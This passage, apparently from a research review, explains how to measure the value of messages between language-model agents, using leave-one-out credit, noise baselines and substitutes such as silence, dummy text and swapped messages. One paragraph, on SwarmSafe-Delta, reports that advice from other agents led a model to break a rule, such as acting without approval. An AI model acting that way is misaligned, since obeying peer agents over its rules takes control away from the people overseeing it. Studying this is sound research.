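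Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for language models in *Wrong but Useful*. For each problem, five copies of a model worked separately from different angles, and each wrote a message with a proposed answer followed by its reasoning. Another copy, the integrator, read all five messages and wrote the final answer. The researchers told the integrator that some proposals might be wrong and that it should check them.

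Yang and colleagues saved the messages and reran only the integrator. They valued each message by its leave-one-out credit, which is the integrator's probability of giving the right answer with all the messages minus its probability with that message left out.

One of the problems is to find how much a rolling mill can reduce the thickness of a metal slab in one pass. The reference answer is about 7 mm, and all five proposals were wrong. One message proposed 1.73 mm but included a formula that gives 7.00. In new runs, the integrator was right in 13 of 40 attempts with all five messages and in none of 20 without this one, so its value was +0.325. When a message proposing 39.67 mm was left out instead, the integrator was right in 19 of 20 attempts, so that message's value was −0.625. Yang and colleagues picked this problem because it includes both a helpful and a harmful message, so it can't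 be used to estimate how common either is.

### How much results vary when nothing changes

Language models can answer identical prompts differently, so a test needs a noise reference, a measure of how much results vary when the tester changes nothing. Yang and colleagues ran the integrator in blocks of seven calls, two with all five messages and five that each left out a different message, and repeated each block five times.

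The two identical calls gave different results about 2.1 per cent of the time for Gemma 4 31B and 7.3 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. Each model had written 5,000 messages, so comparing one call with each message to one call without it would have produced about 105 apparent effects for Gemma and 365 for gpt-oss, even if no message mattered.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tests how wording affects language models in a social-deduction game. As a similar reference, it replays each saved day twice without changes and compares the reworded versions with those replays. It also reuses the saved model outputs up to the first reworded speech, so the versions can't differ before that point.

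Noise can also make messages look more useful to a gate than they are. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) measured headroom, the gain from always choosing, in hindsight, the better of the answers produced with and without a message. Changes that added no relevant content, such as reordering the answer options, created about as much headroom as real messages, so large headroom doesn't show that the messages were useful.

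Repeating the calls reduces the noise, but with thousands of messages some will still look helpful by chance. Yang and colleagues labelled a message helpful or harmful only if the 95 per cent interval for its average effect excluded zero. They then calculated how many messages would get these labels if the seven outcomes in each block were in random order. For Gemma, 73 messages with wrong answers were labelled helpful, about 48 more than expected by chance.

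A second reference shuffled only the five outcomes with a message missing and kept the two full-pool outcomes in place, which reduced the excess to 14. Most of the original excess therefore came from problems where five messages worked better than four, whichever one was missing. Without one of the five benchmarks, the excess fell to 3.9, which could be chance.

### When wrong answers helped

The table shows the results for messages with wrong answers, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

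| Result | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful messages beyond chance | 48.3 (24.8 to 74.1) | 3.6 (−8.7 to 18.8) |
| Harmful messages beyond chance | 29.1 (9.5 to 50.5) | 20.1 (8.1 to 33.3) |
| Average effect of a wrong message, in percentage points | +0.43 | −1.66 |

Clear effects were rare. Gemma wrote at least 2,451 messages with wrong answers, so the 73 labelled as helpful were at most 3 per cent of them.

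Yang and colleagues tested the 73 messages again with 20 new repeats each, and 34 passed. Tests on messages that had shown no effect suggested that chance would produce at most 11 to 21 passes on average, depending on how these controls were scored. Some wrong messages therefore did help. However, the effects averaged only 35 per cent of their original size, as expected when the original selection partly favoured lucky results. Without SciBench, a set of university science problems, only 19 messages passed, fewer than the strictest estimate of 23 for chance. For gpt-oss, 3 of 23 passed under revised scoring, about what chance would produce.

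The automatic grader could mistake a helpful right answer for a helpful wrong one. Two members of the research team checked 25 of Gemma's helpful messages without seeing the grader's verdicts. Both judged the answer wrong in 22 of them, and they disagreed on the other three. A separate automatic check found that the reasoning in 6 of the 73 messages later reached the right answer, and excluding these messages changed the excess only slightly.

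### What selecting by correctness loses

Yang and colleagues also compared two rules for removing at most one message from each pool of five. The first used replays to find the message whose removal helped most. The second used the same replays and information about which answers were right, but could only remove a random right message, remove a random wrong one or keep all five. The researchers tested each choice on replays that the rule had not used.

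For Gemma, the first rule was 1.61 percentage points more accurate, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.25. About 89 per cent of this gap came from the 367 of 999 problems where all five answers were wrong. The second rule cannot rank messages in such a pool, so it would treat the two rolling-mill messages alike. When a pool contained both right and wrong answers, the two rules almost always did equally well. For gpt-oss, the gap was 0.74 points, but removing a single problem meant it was no longer clearly above zero.

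These results don't offer a practical way to choose messages. The first rule needed the reference answers and used 56 model calls per problem, including grading. Yang and colleagues also tried a trained ranking model and a language-model judge, which had neither the reference answers nor as many calls, and both did about as well as removing a message at random.

The team's own format also caused some of the errors that the messages corrected. The same model, alone, solved 65 per cent of the problems for which all five proposals were wrong. On problems the model could solve alone, asking for the reasoning before the answer reduced the share of wrong proposals from 52 to 32.5 per cent. Overall, the Gemma team was no more accurate than a single copy of the model, so a message can help the integrator even when the team is not worth using.

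### What to put in the message's place

Deleting a message removes its content, but also its length, its format and any sign that someone sent a message. Yang and colleagues split the effect for wrong messages that had helped in the original replays by replacing each one with neutral text of the same word count. The real messages raised accuracy by 25.5 points compared with deletion and by 20.0 points compared with neutral text. The remaining 5.5 points came from having some text there.

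Another option is to substitute a real message from a different episode, which keeps the usual style and format but breaks the connection with the current situation. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the speaker always names the correct one. The listener obeys the message, but if it hears nothing, it follows its own clue, which is right 90 per cent of the time.

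| What the listener receives | Expected return | Credit for the real message |
|---|---|---|
| The real message | 10 | – |
| Silence | 9.2 | +0.8 |
| A message from another game | 6 | +4 |
| A message from a game with the other answer | 2 | +8 |

Only the comparison with silence measures what the team would lose without the message. Swapping messages shows how much the listener relies on their content, but the resulting credit includes the harm done by false information. A swapped message can also be right by chance, as half of them are in the third row. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids this in one test by swapping only between questions with different answers, which makes every swapped message misleading.

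Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* that dummy text has its own problems. Pairs of small language models exchanged one-sentence messages before each round of a repeated game. The experimenters then replayed each decision with a different message and read the probability of each action directly from the model, which avoids the noise of sampling actions. The dummy text was a few unrelated facts, such as the colour of the sky. The table shows by how many percentage points each text reduced the expected rate of switching actions between rounds, compared with no message.

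| Text before the decision | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Granite 3.3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Dummy text, labelled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Dummy text, labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

A positive figure means steadier play, not necessarily better play. Granite's play was almost equally steady with the real message and with the message deleted. With the real message, it was about 3 points less steady than with plain dummy text, but 10 points steadier than with the same dummy text under the partner's name. Irrelevant facts may affect play when they seem to come from a partner, because the player may take them as a sign of what the partner will do.

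Using two substitutes together can reveal effects that cancel out. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied language models that pass internal numerical states to each other instead of text. They split the total effect of a message into two parts:

real message − no message = (another problem's message − no message) + (real message − another problem's message)

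For Qwen3 4B on 100 school maths problems, the message had a total effect of −1.0 percentage points. Receiving any message through this channel lowered the result by 6.2 points, and the message's content raised it by 5.2. A test that only deleted the message would have suggested that it hardly mattered. On a harder set of problems, the total effect was a gain of 15.0 points, of which 8.3 came from receiving any message and 6.7 from the content, so more than half of the gain remained when the message was about the wrong problem.

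Different substitutes for a message give more similar results when the recipient is used to all of them. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of agents to tell each other their private states with seven symbols, one of which meant silence. Sending any other symbol incurred a small penalty, so silence was common. In the test, Wu and Xiao forced an error in one message, let the sender notice it and send another, and then changed only the recipient's copy of that second message.

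The replay tests compared the real message with silence and with a symbol the same sender had used at the same step of another episode. They also subtracted the value an ordinary message would have had at that step, to isolate the benefit of correcting the error. The correction raised the recipient's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points compared with silence and by 7.9 compared with the swapped symbol. Both differences were positive in all ten training runs.

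The agreement did not hold when a sender's state changed partway through an episode. The sender's update was then worth 38.7 points compared with silence but only 25.1 compared with a swapped symbol. A swapped message should come from the same sender, because separately trained pairs used different codes. When senders were matched with receivers from other pairs, messages did more harm than good in 51 of 90 pairings.

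The best substitute depends on what the test is for. Deletion suits a gate that decides whether to send a message, while dummy or swapped messages help to explain why a message had an effect. The choice also changes estimates of harm. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether advice from other agents led a language model to break a rule, such as by acting without approval. The model broke the rule in 21.4 per cent of cases with the real message, 5.0 per cent with a neutral message in the same format and 1.0 per cent with no message. The real message therefore added 16.4 percentage points compared with the neutral message and 20.3 compared with none.

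In a different set of tasks, the model needed information in the message to follow the rules. Delivering the message led to a share of safely completed tasks 74.2 percentage points higher than deleting it did, so hiding messages is not safer in general.

None of these substitutes measures effects that build up over many messages if the tester keeps the earlier history fixed. In complete games, Lorè and colleagues found that communication reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 points, although deleting the latest message from a replay made almost no difference. Earlier messages had already shaped the history that Granite read before each decision. Measuring their effect would require changing an early message and playing the rest of the game again, as C3 reruns the later agents in a team.
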